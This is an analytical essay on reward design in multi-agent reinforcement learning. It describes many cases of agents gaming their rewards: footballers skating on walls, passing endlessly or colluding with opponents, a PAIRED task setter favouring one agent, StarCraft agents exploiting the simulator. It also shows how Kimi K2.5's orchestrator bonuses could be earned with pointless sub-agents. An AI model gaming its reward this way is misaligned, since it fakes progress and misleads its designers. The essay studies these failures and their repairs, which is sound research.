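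Both behaviours still appeared when agents were rewarded only for checkpoints and goals. Agents skated on the walls to avoid opponents. One would carry the ball through the first two checkpoints and pass to a teammate waiting at the third. When an opponent stood in the way, some bounced the ball off a wall to reach a teammate.

The wall reward looks tiny next to a goal, since one point scored is worth about 667 rewards at the top of the wall (2/0.003). The number needed to match a goal is actually higher, because a team that scores has also collected checkpoint rewards on the way. If a lap has four checkpoints numbered 1 to 4, as the description of play suggests, they add 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 0.5 and raise the number to about 833.

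### Best policy, or just the first one learned?

An agent that skates on the wall forever might have found the best policy for its reward, in which case only a different reward would help. But it might also have settled on a worse policy because skating on the wall earned reward immediately, while a goal came much later. Better exploration or a different opponent might then be enough.

The published numbers cannot settle this, since Iskander and colleagues give neither the discount factor nor the interval between payments. Both matter a great deal. Their agents chose a new action once every 15 updates of the game's physics. Suppose that γ was 0.99 per decision and that a player could stay at the top of the wall indefinitely:

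| How often the wall reward arrives | Reward per decision | Value of skating forever |
|---|---|---|
| Once per decision | 0.003 | 0.003/(1 − 0.99) = 0.3 |
| At every physics update | 0.045 | 0.045/(1 − 0.99) = 4.5 |

A point scored immediately is worth 2, and one scored 50 decisions later is worth 1.21. Giving up scoring would be a bad mistake if the skating reward came once per decision, but the right choice if it came at every update. Even with one reward per decision, a discount factor γ above 0.9985 would make skating forever worth more than an immediate point.

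The word "unlearned" is some evidence that skating yielded more reward than scoring. If the agents could already score, they had experienced both rewards and still moved away from goals. But Iskander and colleagues describe the wall reward as "more immediate", which fits the other explanation just as well, and they cover the failed rewards in only one paragraph and one graph.

### A means without its end

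Experiments at the games company Electronic Arts give a clearer example of agents getting stuck. In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) trained one player against one scripted opponent in a simple ball game. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, lost by about one goal to four when its rewards were +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. The researchers then added rewards of +0.8 for gaining the ball and −0.8 for losing it. With these, the agent chased its opponent, took the ball and shot, and it won by about four goals to one.

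A second algorithm, PPO, also went wrong with the same reward. Its agent got the ball and then wandered around its own half until time ran out. The scripted opponent never chased anyone there, so the agent could safely keep the ball without shooting.

Ignoring discounting, an attack that ends in a goal gains 1 and one that ends in a lost ball loses at least 0.8. Attacking is therefore better than keeping the ball only if it succeeds more than 44% of the time (0.8/1.8). A beginner whose attacks succeed one time in ten would lose at least 0.62 per attack on average, so it does better by keeping the ball. But if it never attacks, it won't improve enough to make attacking the better choice.

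The DQN agent's results suggest that attacking would have earned more reward in the end. If four out of five attacks score and the fifth loses the ball and concedes a goal, the average gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.44, compared with 0 for keeping the ball. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that PPO was stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. When they trained it against the DQN agent instead of the script, with the reward unchanged, it won by about six to one. The contest was lopsided because the DQN agent had stopped learning and PPO could adapt to the way it played. Still, the result shows that the PPO agent's own half was safe because of the opponent's script as well as the reward.

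In a team, whether a means leads to its end can depend on where the teammates are. Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Complex Domains*, trained simulated rovers with separate rewards for approaching points of interest and for approaching other rovers. They illustrate the difficulty with a case where two rovers must be at a point together for the team to score:

| Situation | If the rover approaches a point | If it approaches another rover |
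|---|---|---|
| No rover is at a point | No score | No score |
| A partner waits at the point ahead, and a third rover is elsewhere | The team scores | No score |
| A partner waits at a point on one side, and an empty point lies on the other | No score at the empty point | The team scores |

When a rover trains on the skill of driving to a point, it is alone with that point, and driving there is always a good choice. In the team task, the same behaviour may leave it parked beside an empty point.

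Klinkhammer and colleagues measure this with what they call alignment. The alignment of a skill reward in a given state is the share of pairs of available actions in which the action with the higher skill reward also has the higher team reward. Reporting only an average over all states would hide the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

### What two agents can collect together

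A pass needs two players, but two teammates who stand near each other and exchange the ball every five steps, for a reward of 0.1 per pass, can still run the loop worth 2.04. Iskander and colleagues do not give the size of their pass reward or describe how their agents exploited it, but an exchange like this is the most obvious possibility.

Opponents can also fall into such a loop. Suppose both sides are learning, and a player earns 1 for each steal and loses nothing when robbed. Two opponents take turns stealing the ball from each other every five steps. Each steals once every ten steps, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99^10), or about 10.5, to the one that steals first. Neither has any reason to shoot. The scripted opponents of Yang and colleagues could not have learned to take part, so training against a script would not reveal this flaw.

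Something similar happened in Roller Champions. Iskander and colleagues did not penalize agents for the other team's rewards, so they needed self-play, in which agents learn by playing against versions of themselves, to keep the two opposing teams from collaborating. They do not describe the collaboration or explain why self-play stopped it. One plausible reason is that self-play exposed the agents to a wide range of opponents, including some that would just take the ball and score.

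Penalties work more directly. If a team loses m times whatever its opponents earn, two teams that each collect r are both left with (1 − m)r. Collusion therefore still earns each team half of r at m = 0.5, but earns nothing at m = 1, where the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

The penalty also changed how the agents played:

| Penalty for the opponents' rewards | Resulting style |
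|---|---|
| Full (zero-sum) | Cautious and defensive, with no attempts at goals worth several points |
| Half | Balanced, with frequent attempts at such goals and sophisticated defence |
| None | Quick to learn such goals, slow to learn good defence |

The caution fits the earlier example of attack and defence, because an extra lap gives opponents more time to take the ball. The setting that best prevents collusion therefore differs from the one that produces the most varied play. Ubisoft used the multiplier to create different levels of difficulty.

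Penalties can also teach agents to avoid acting. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), two agents played the table-tennis game Pong, and both lost reward whenever either missed the ball. This was meant to make them cooperate, and they did learn to keep long rallies going, often by hitting the ball straight across. But they also learned to delay serving, since play could only bring them penalties.

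Dharna and colleagues retell a more elaborate case of collusion from PAIRED, a method for generating training tasks. One agent sets tasks for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The task setter's reward increases with the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, which should lead it to set tasks that are hard but possible. In a robotics version, the task setter could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an attempt. It apparently learned to tell the two agents apart, made the task easier for the antagonist and applied stronger forces to the protagonist. The researchers never fully worked out how it recognised them. Neither the task setter nor the antagonist could have produced such a large gap in scores alone, and the protagonist learned little from tasks that were made harder only for it.

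### Teammates after the same credit

If only the player who makes a steal earns a reward, every teammate has a reason to try for the steal. Suppose two defenders face two opponents, one of whom has the ball. A defender who chases the ball alone makes the steal 60% of the time. If both chase it, they get in each other's way, and each makes the steal 25% of the time. The table gives a defender's expected reward if each steal earns 1.

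| This defender's choice | The other chases the ball | The other marks the free opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chase the ball | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Mark the free opponent | 0 | 0 |

Each defender gets more reward by chasing, whatever the other does, so both chase. Because they compete for the credit, they make 0.5 steals together, where one chaser would have made 0.6, and they leave an opponent free near their goal.

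Rewarding both defenders for any steal by the team would fix this example. When one chases, the other would then expect 0.6 from marking and 0.5 from joining the chase. But a shared reward brings back the credit problem, as Zhao and colleagues found in two-against-two matches. They trained one player, while scripts controlled its teammate and both opponents. When they gave the agent the ±0.8 possession reward for any win or loss of the ball by its team, it learned no useful attack or defence, and the team lost.

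They then paid the ±0.8 only when the agent itself won or lost the ball. The team began to win, largely through one player:

| | Learning agent | Scripted teammate | Each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of goals | 54% | 20% | 13% |
| Share of possession | 30% | 18% | 26% |

The teammate had the ball less often than either opponent. Zhao and colleagues saw this as a problem and began looking for a reward that would make the agent help its teammate. It may not be a problem for a designer who only wants to win. The scripted teammate could not learn to compete for the ball, so the experiment shows one player crowding out another, but not the rivalry in the constructed example. Two learning agents with this reward could develop that rivalry, or one could dominate while the other became lazy.

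### Everyone picks the same skill

A reward that is sensible for one agent can draw a whole team to the same place. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) rewards each player for getting closer to the ball until it is near enough to kick. Each player gets the large reward for reaching the ball only the first time, which prevents it from vibrating beside the ball to collect that reward repeatedly. Teammates can still crowd around the ball, because each of them can earn the same reward by running to it.

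*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) instead rewards only the closest player's approach to the ball, at 0.1 times the distance gained. The aim is to get at least one player to the ball, and a second player running after the first adds nothing. The researchers use this reward early in training and remove it when they introduce opponents.

Agents can also crowd together for reasons other than a faulty skill reward. In Roller Champions, agents with only the standard team reward were clumped together after 12 million training steps but had spread across the arena by 20 million. In some earlier models, teammates skated together for the whole match. Iskander and colleagues suspected a rule that gave extra speed to anyone skating close behind another player. After Ubisoft weakened this speed bonus, the agents mostly took up separate positions.

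The problem also depends on which reward trains the choice of skill. Suppose three footballers each choose the skill with the higher expected skill reward, which is 0.3 steals for defending and 0.2 goals for attacking. All three will defend. If they learn the choice from the team reward, as the two-level agents described earlier can, the third defender has a reason to attack instead, but it still has to discover this from a reward that all three share.

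In work by Klinkhammer and colleagues, eighteen rovers faced this choice on a larger scale. They started together in the middle of a map with six points of interest, and the team scored at a point only if three rovers were there at once. An even split would put exactly three at each point. A reward for being near teammates doesn't help here, because the rovers start in a cluster and can earn it without moving. A reward for approaching points gets them moving but does nothing to bring three to the same point.

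The researchers trained policies on seven such rewards and let each rover switch, at every step, to the policy whose reward was best aligned with the team's score. These teams did better than teams that followed any single reward throughout and teams trained with difference rewards, which run into the rock-and-pebbles problem here. The advantage was relatively larger on a bigger map with 30 rovers and ten points. So the separate rewards did contain useful information, and the harm came from following one of them in situations where it no longer helped the team.

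### When hand-written rewards work

Some hand-written rewards have worked well, including the possession reward that helped the DQN agent win and the two scripted skill rewards that beat Yang and colleagues' own method. The successful version of Roller Champions also rewards checkpoints, which are a means to scoring. A team has to pass them in order, with the ball, to open the goal, whereas it can keep skating on a wall without getting any closer to scoring.

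Comparing the size of a small reward with that of a goal is a natural first check, though a poor one if used alone:

| Study | Small reward | Goal | Small rewards equal to one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.8 for winning the ball | 1 | 1.25 |
| Iskander and colleagues | Up to 0.003 for wall skating | 2 per point | 667 |
| *Diversity is Strength* | 0.0003 for holding the ball | 1 | 3,333 |
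| *Learning Agile Soccer Skills* | 0.1 × forward speed | 1,000 | 10,000 at a speed of 1 |

Zhao and colleagues' reward worked for one of the two algorithms discussed above, even though it looks by far the most dangerous by this measure. An agent that wins the ball repeatedly must also lose it repeatedly, and each loss takes away the 0.8 it gained. Wall skating has no such penalty. The ratio is of little use unless the designer also knows how often an agent can collect the reward and what it must give up to collect it again.

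The two other studies in the table keep their small rewards far below the value of a goal. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) uses its reward for holding the ball to train a cautious style of football. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a two-legged robot for one-on-one matches, so the robot has no teammate to crowd or compete with. It could earn its speed reward by running in circles, but it would have to collect that reward 10,000 times to equal one goal. Designers still write rewards like these to produce a particular style. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) gives its footballers an adjustable reward for each kind of behaviour, including holding the ball, but gives the reward for a goal to all teammates.

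Automatic tuning can help balance the rewards. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), the training process adjusted the weights of several football rewards. Early in a match, the agents' estimates of future reward came mostly from the small shaping rewards. Once one side had a clear advantage, they came mostly from goals.

Adding more rewards makes them harder to balance, even when the weights are tuned automatically. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) describes adding rewards for coordinated play to a scheme that already worked. The players moved and controlled the ball about as well as before, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal fell by roughly 30%, and the teams did worse overall. The researchers blame conflicts between the rewards and the difficulty of tuning so many weights with a population of only 16. This failure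 was harder to spot than a player vibrating beside the ball or skating up a wall, because the teams still played good football and the loss showed only in comparison with the simpler reward.

Agents can still find exploits after the skill rewards are removed. In early StarCraft experiments without shaping, the agents' reward rose as if they were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought for them. In a game of hide-and-seek with no boundaries, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. In both cases, the agents pursued the right result, and the fault was in the simulator.

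Still, a skill may not need its own reward. The robots in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) see the pitch only through their own cameras, so they often have to look for the ball. They learned to do this, and to block shots, from the reward for playing football, with no separate reward for finding the ball.

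## Testing and repairing hand-written rewards

A designer can look for such exploits before relying on a trained team. The five tests below follow from published failures, but some have more direct support than others.

| Test | Sign of a failure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Record the team's true outcome separately from the training reward | The reward rises while the outcome stalls or falls | Experiments |
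| Work out the cheapest way to collect each term, for one agent and for two acting together | The cheapest way skips the outcome and earns more than achieving it | Reasoning |
| Train on each term alone, then on the full reward with each term removed | A term alone draws agents away from the goal, or the team does at least as well without it | Experiments, mostly on groups of terms |
| Change the teammates and opponents | The team does well only in the company it trained in | A small experiment and reasoning |
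| Train for longer and with larger networks | The outcome improves, then gets worse | Experiments |

### Running the tests

*Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides clear evidence for keeping a separate record of team results. In its football experiment, four learning agents attacked a goal defended by a scripted team. The team reward was 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, and agents could also earn individual rewards for passing, shooting, possession and positioning. Some teams trained on the individual rewards alone for 50 million steps, and every 500,000 steps the researchers counted their goals over 50 games. At first these teams scored far more than teams trained only on goals. After about 15 million steps their scoring declined, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agents finding a better way to earn individual rewards.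 Someone watching only those rewards would probably have seen steady progress.

Recording the outcome separately is useful even when it is part of the reward. Jha and colleagues tracked success, token use and communication alongside the reward of their language-model teams. Under their formula, a team that succeeds 80% of the time and uses 60% of its tokens gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. If it cuts its token use to 20% and its success rate drops to 75%, its average reward rises to 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71, even though the team has got worse at its task.

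The second test needs only arithmetic. In the football experiment, a completed pass earned 0.4 and a pass that lost the ball earned −0.4. Suppose two players pass to each other every ten steps, so each makes a pass every 20 steps, and only the passer earns the reward. With the study's discount factor of 0.993, the first passer's total discounted reward is 0.4/(1 − 0.993^20), or about 3.05. A team trained on the sum of both kinds of reward would get 1 for a goal and 0.16 for shooting from a good position, and the goal would end the episode, so by this calculation the players should never shoot.

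None of the trained teams played this way. They dribbled into the box and shot, which was easier to learn and good enough against that opponent. The penalty for lost passes may also have discouraged passing, since passing gains nothing on average unless more than half the passes succeed, and agents early in training may never reach that rate. The calculation can therefore show that a reward can be exploited, but not that training will find the exploit.

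The designer should also check whether success triggers a penalty. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, three agents had to reach a small landmark at the same moment, and each lost reward for colliding with the others. Each agent was five times the size of the landmark, so they could not succeed without colliding. A designer could find this conflict before any training just by comparing the sizes.

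Testing reward terms separately soon takes a lot of training. With four kinds of individual reward, there are ten versions to try: each alone, each removed, all of them, and none. Four runs of 50 million steps for each version come to 2 billion steps. Wang and colleagues compared only the individual rewards as a group, the team reward alone, and various combinations of the two. Removing a term can also introduce a fault that the term was preventing. Wang and colleagues' players gained 0.03 for winning the ball back and lost 0.03 for losing it. Without that penalty, players could build up reward by repeatedly losing the ball and winning it back.

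Changing the opponent can change what an agent learns. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, an agent that hid in its own half from a scripted opponent learned to win against a trained one. Wang and colleagues used a scripted side set to difficulty 0.05 on a scale that goes up to 1, so their results are little evidence of how the same rewards would work against good defenders. Another test is to swap in teammates from a separate training run. If the score drops sharply, the original players may have depended on a routine they had learned only with each other. It is also worth trying an opponent that is still learning, since this could expose a loop in which the two sides keep stealing the ball from each other.

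Longer training would have been needed to expose the problem in the football experiment, where a team trained on individual rewards for only 10 million steps would have passed. In the traffic experiments, stopping on the ramp appeared only as the networks grew, so a test with small networks would have missed it. Neither longer training nor larger networks can prove a reward safe, since the next exploit may need a little more training than the designer can run.

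### Five repairs and what they cost

Deleting a faulty term is the simplest repair, but agents may then learn slowly or not at all. The footballers trained only on goals eventually scored as many as any other team, though they needed almost all of the 50 million steps. In three smaller tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, teams trained only on the team reward learned little or nothing.

A designer can instead pay the term only when the outcome follows, for example by rewarding passes only if the attack ends in a goal. Endless passing then earns nothing. However, the bonus becomes as rare as the goals, so it is little help to a beginner, and it can still distort play. Suppose each extra pass takes five steps and adds 0.1 to the reward for a goal, which is otherwise worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an attack with n extra passes is worth

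(1 + 0.1n) × 0.99^(5n).

This peaks at about 1.21 when n = 10, so the team would do best to delay its shot by 50 steps. Rewarding at most one pass would remove most of the problem.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) applies a similar condition to a limit on the length of a single model's answers. A correct answer earns the reward only if it stays within a token budget, but the budget applies only to problems that the model already solves often enough. Training alternates between periods with and without this rule. The method cut output length by 25–30% on average with a negligible effect on performance.

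Another repair turns the term into a potential and rewards agents for changes in its value. For example, suppose an agent is penalized at every step by its distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark. When it discovers one landmark and the next is 1 unit away, the penalty jumps from 0 to 1. If it walks there in ten equal steps, the penalties total 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1 = 5.5, so finding the first landmark has made it worse off. If the potential is minus the distance and there is no discounting, the agent instead loses 1 on the discovery and regains 1 on the walk.

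This repair requires a term that can be written as the value of a state, so it suits rewards based on distance better than rewards for passes. Wang and colleagues claim that potentials preserve the team's objective but cannot guide agents to the best policy in practice. They did not include potentials in their comparisons, so their experiments don't test this claim.

Fading a term out means the agents train on the team reward alone by the end, but they may lose what the term taught them. Wang and colleagues tested an abrupt version, switching from individual rewards to the team reward partway through training. In football, the agents began to score more goals after the switch, but in a pursuit task they gradually forgot their skills and fell back towards the level of teams that never had individual rewards. Fading also doesn't help a team that is stuck in a bad habit and never tries anything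 else.

The remaining option is to use the hand-written reward term only to train a separate policy, which helps with exploration while another policy learns the team's real objective. This requires more networks and more tuning. The main example here is IRAT, described below.

### Kimi K2.5's faded bonuses

Kimi K2.5 can work as a swarm, in which an orchestrator shares out a task among sub-agents. The orchestrator's reward for an answer y to a task x is

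r(x, y) = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

The last term, r_perf, scores the success and quality of the answer. According to the Kimi Team, the other two each address a particular failure:

- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. It is there to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything as a single agent.
- r_finish rewards the share of assigned subtasks that sub-agents complete. It is there to prevent "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator launches many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way.

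Both weights shrink to zero over training, but the technical report doesn't give their starting values, the schedule, or a formula for either bonus. The Kimi Team call the first bonus an "instantiation reward", so it seems to reward parallel work whether or not that work saves time.

The easiest way to earn both bonuses is to launch many sub-agents with trivial subtasks that they are sure to finish. A completion bonus discourages impossible subtasks but not pointless ones. Even after the bonuses have faded, the formula doesn't penalize the orchestrator for launching sub-agents it doesn't need.

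*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) also combines a reward for a correct answer with rewards for parallel work and efficiency. Its parallelism reward is all or nothing, based on a threshold for the number of calls in a round, which limits how much an orchestrator can gain by making unnecessary calls.

### Counting the longest branch

Moonshot also limited how long the swarm could work, using a measure called critical steps. The orchestrator works in stages. In each stage, the measure counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent working in parallel:

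critical steps = Σ_t (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t)).

Suppose the task is to check 60 web pages, at one step per page, and launching a group of sub-agents takes one step.

| How the work is divided | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator checks all 60 pages | 60 | 60 |
| Six sub-agents check ten pages each | 11 | 61 |
| One sub-agent checks 50 pages, five check two each | 51 | 61 |
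| Six check ten pages each, six more do one needless step each | 11 | 67 |

A limit on critical steps favours an even split because only the longest branch counts. It does not penalise the six needless sub-agents in the last row, because they use more compute without adding to the waiting time.

The sub-agents do not learn during this training. They are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations. The Kimi Team say that training them too would make learning unstable and leave it unclear which agent had earned the reward. Freezing the sub-agents leaves the orchestrator as the only learner, but it also means they can't learn to work better with the orchestrator. Training started with small sub-agents to save compute, then moved on to larger ones.

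### What Moonshot measured

The swarm outscored a single K2.5 agent on all three benchmarks that the Kimi Team report.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, hard research questions on the web | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, gathering many items of information | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score in at most a third of the time, and sometimes in less than a quarter. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together.

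These figures compare a swarm with one agent, and some of the gap has little to do with the reward. On BrowseComp, a single agent that discards its history whenever the history grows too long scored 74.9, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Each of the swarm's sub-agents could take up to 100 steps on that benchmark, so the swarm may have done much more work. Moonshot also designed its own benchmark to favor parallel work.

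The Kimi Team assert their account of the reward without publishing the runs that would test it. They publish no run without r_parallel, so they do not show how often serial collapse occurs. They also publish no run without r_finish, with constant weights, or with sub-agents that learn too. The team also chose training tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time. Together with the limit on critical steps, these tasks would push an orchestrator towards parallel work even without a bonus. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell which parts of the scheme are necessary.

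Later Kimi models seem to have kept the general approach. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* still describes training only the orchestrator and rewarding the quality of the result, parallelism and the completion of subtasks. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page that covers the newer K3 Swarm, names the same training method and claims a 3 to 4.5-fold cut in critical steps. K2.5's report gave the same range for time saved. This doesn't establish whether K3's reward still has the same terms.

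### IRAT's two policies

In Wang and colleagues' method, Individual Reward Assisted Team Policy Learning (IRAT), each agent has two policies. The individual policy learns from the agent's individual reward and chooses the actions during training. The team policy learns from the team reward in the same games, with a correction because the individual policy chose the actions. After training, the agent uses only the team policy.

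IRAT limits how far the two policies diverge by comparing the probabilities they give to each action. Suppose the individual policy passes with probability 0.3 and the team policy with probability 0.6. If passing earned more individual reward than expected, raising the 0.3 brings the policies closer, so IRAT makes the larger of two candidate updates. If passing earned less, lowering the 0.3 would move them further apart, so IRAT makes the smaller update.

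IRAT also penalises the overall difference between the two policies. Early in training, this mainly pulls the team policy towards the individual one, so the team policy learns basic skills. Later, it mainly pulls the individual policy towards the team one, so the agent explores in ways that help the team. In tests without this later pull, results gradually fell towards those of training on individual rewards alone.

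They tested the method on three small tasks in which the individual reward had different faults:

| Individual reward | What the agent gains by | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Getting close to prey and hitting it | Two or more agents hitting the same prey |
| Misleading | Staying near an undiscovered landmark | Two or more agents at a landmark together, then a move to the next |
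| Conflicting | Approaching a landmark without colliding | Three agents at the landmark together, which forces a collision |

With the helpful reward, IRAT did best and training on individual rewards alone came second. Adding the team and individual rewards did worse than using the individual rewards alone. Wang and colleagues blame this partly on distance penalties cancelling out the positive team reward. When they replaced the penalty with a positive reward of 1/(0.05 + distance), the other methods that used individual rewards improved. But this reward also rises much more steeply near the prey, so the change of sign may not fully explain the improvement.

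With the misleading reward, the other methods found at most one of the two landmarks, while IRAT's agents gave up some individual reward late in training to earn a higher team reward. With the conflicting reward, agents trained on individual rewards alone became less likely to complete the joint attack as they learned to avoid collisions. Two methods that balanced both rewards within one policy also got worse. IRAT's agents accepted the collisions and earned a much higher team reward than any of the others.

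In football, IRAT averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. By the end, teams trained only on goals had caught up, so IRAT's advantage over them was faster training. Teams trained on the sum of both rewards finished lower.

IRAT is meant to avoid the work of choosing weights for a combined reward, but it has its own settings. The strength of each pull and the limit on updates change during training, and the researchers used different schedules for different tasks. The pull towards the team policy ended at 1.0 in the pursuit task, 2.0 in the landmark search and 0.005 in football.

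The method also depends on the individual reward being useful at first. All the training games come from the individual policy, so the team policy can learn to score only if the individual policy sometimes scores. Even the conflicting reward drew agents to the landmark before it kept them apart. Wang and colleagues did not test a reward like the one for wall skating. Such a reward might lead agents away from scoring before the team policy had trained on enough goals to correct them.

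## Learning each agent's reward instead of writing it

IRAT limits the damage a poor individual reward can do, but a person still has to write that reward. Other methods learn each agent's reward by adjusting it during training, and most of them keep the adjustments that improve the team's score.

### A reward that evaluates and a reward that guides

A reward function ranks policies by their expected return, and it also guides the agent's learning or planning algorithm. The same function usually serves both purposes, but a designer can use a separate function for each.

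Suppose a robot plans by looking three moves ahead, and the nearest parcel is five moves away. A reward of 1 per parcel ranks the robot's possible behaviours correctly, but every three-move plan earns 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer one direction. A small bonus for squares it has not visited lately would get this particular robot moving and lead it to more parcels, even though the bonus would be a bad measure of success.

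Liu, Singh and colleagues, in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, took this distinction from work on single agents and turned it into a problem for teams. The team reward only evaluates. Each agent i gets a guidance reward R_i from a set of candidates, and the multi-agent optimal rewards problem is to find

(R₁\*, …, R_n\*) = argmax E[U(h)], over all choices of R₁, …, R_n.

Here h is the history produced when agents guided by those rewards act together, and U(h) is the average team reward per step in that history. The goal is to choose the individual rewards that lead to the highest expected average team reward.

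The learned reward depends on the agents as well as on the task. For example, a robot that looks ten moves ahead would not need the bonus. A difference reward, by contrast, depends only on the team's score.

If the team reward is itself one of the candidates, the best candidate can't do worse than using the team reward for everyone. This guarantee is weak because it leaves out the computing time the search takes. Liu and colleagues therefore set a harder test, in which every agent has the same computing time per decision. They compare agents that spend some of that time improving their reward with agents that spend all of it on planning.

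### Food-Shelter and Pursuit

The experiments tested this with two agents on small grids. Both agents saw the whole grid and had a perfect model of how it worked, but they could not communicate. Each predicted its partner's next action from how often the partner had chosen each action. To pick a move, an agent simulated 50 to 500 possible futures, each 2 to 8 steps long.

Its guidance reward was

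R_i = team reward + θ_i × (1 − 1/c_i),

where c_i is the number of steps since the agent was last on its present square. Staying put gives c = 1 and a bonus of 0, while coming back after ten steps gives 0.9θ. A positive θ sends the agent to places it has not seen lately, and a negative one keeps it near where it has been. Each θ started at 0, and a gradient method moved it in the direction that seemed to raise the team reward.

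| | Food-Shelter | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 × 5, with five walled corridors | 5 × 5, open |
| Team reward | +1 for gathering food, −1 while the shelter is broken | +1 for trapping the prey in a corner |
| Best | A separate learned reward for each agent | One learned reward for both agents |
| Next | One learned reward for both, slightly behind | Separate learned rewards |
| Worst | The team reward as given, far behind | The team reward as given |

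This order held at every limit on computing time, so the time spent on learning a reward was worth it in both tasks.

In Food-Shelter, the shelter breaks with probability 0.3 at each step and stays broken until an agent repairs it. If both agents leave for ten steps, the chance that it is still standing when they return is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Food appears at the end of one corridor and, once gathered, reappears in another. One agent should therefore stay while the other searches. In most runs, one agent's θ ended near zero and the other's slightly above it, and the runs without this pattern scored lower. The agents had learned to divide the work in a way that fully sharing agents in Cleanup did not.

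Liu and colleagues also measured how far the two agents' jobs differed. They calculated the share of each agent's gathering and repair actions that were gathering, then took the difference between the two shares. The difference is 1 when one agent only gathers food and the other only repairs the shelter. Agents with learned rewards specialised far more, except at the greatest planning depths, where agents using the plain team reward specialised at least as much. Agents that plan that far ahead can foresee the consequences of leaving the shelter, so they don't need a special reward for staying there.

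Pursuit has no separate roles. In most runs the two θs ended up close together, and runs in which they differed did worse. Sharing a reward meant averaging the two agents' gradients, which probably gave a less noisy estimate, though the experiment does not isolate that effect. Separate rewards are therefore useful when the task has distinct jobs, but can slightly hurt performance when it does not.

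### LIIR and the gradient of the team's return

Few learning agents have a perfect model of their environment. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) showed how a single agent can learn a reward without one. The method improved learning in all 15 Atari games tried and in four of five simulated control tasks with delayed rewards. Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, extended it to teams. LIIR has a trainable function that gives each agent an intrinsic reward at every step. A round of training works like this:

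1. The agents play. For each agent, the algorithm adds λ times its intrinsic reward to the team reward at every step. The discounted sum is the agent's proxy return, which a separate critic for that agent learns to estimate.
2. Each agent's policy takes a small step that should raise its proxy return.
3. The algorithm works out how that step would have changed if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different, and whether the change would have raised the team's return. It adjusts the intrinsic reward accordingly.

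To see the last step, take a policy with a single setting, whose value after the update is p′, and an intrinsic reward with a single setting η. With J for the expected team return, the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = dJ/dp′ × dp′/dη.

Suppose raising η by 0.1 would have moved p′ from 0.52 to 0.53, so dp′/dη = 0.1. Suppose also that J rises by 2 for each unit of p′. Then dJ/dη = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is positive, so the algorithm raises η. The calculation is the same for real networks, which have many thousands of settings.

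Learning the intrinsic reward spares the designer from picking a feature such as time since the last visit, which Liu and colleagues had to do. The main weakness of this approach is that the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the intrinsic reward if the team has never earned any reward, because the data then give no sign that any change of policy would help.

Du and colleagues tested LIIR on four StarCraft battles and reported that it compared well with existing methods. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published the reviews and their reply. All three reviewers saw little novelty in the method, though two praised its results. One asked whether the agents were really learning different rewards, since many of the plotted reward curves overlapped. Du and colleagues replied that most agents might have similar observations and hence similar rewards. They also reported that λ was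 0.01 and that other values made little difference.

In their reply, Du and colleagues report one check on the learned intrinsic rewards. Over 100 test games, they took every attack an agent made with less than half its health and computed the cosine similarity between the intrinsic rewards and the health values. It was 0.55 in one battle and 0.67 in another. They concluded that the intrinsic reward is generally low for attacking when health is low.

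That conclusion is shaky because cosine similarity, in its usual form, does not measure whether two lists rise and fall together. If health were spread evenly between zero and one half, an intrinsic reward with the same positive value for every attack would have a similarity to health of √3/2, or 0.87, which is higher than either reported figure. Du and colleagues ran a better check in a toy game where two agents each move a number towards a target. They compared the intrinsic rewards for moves towards the target with those for moves away from it, and judged the result reasonable.

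Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that LIIR did poorly in a foraging game with rare rewards, which fits the weakness described above. But it also did poorly in one StarCraft battle with frequent rewards, so rare rewards don't fully explain its results. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they ran every method with five random seeds.

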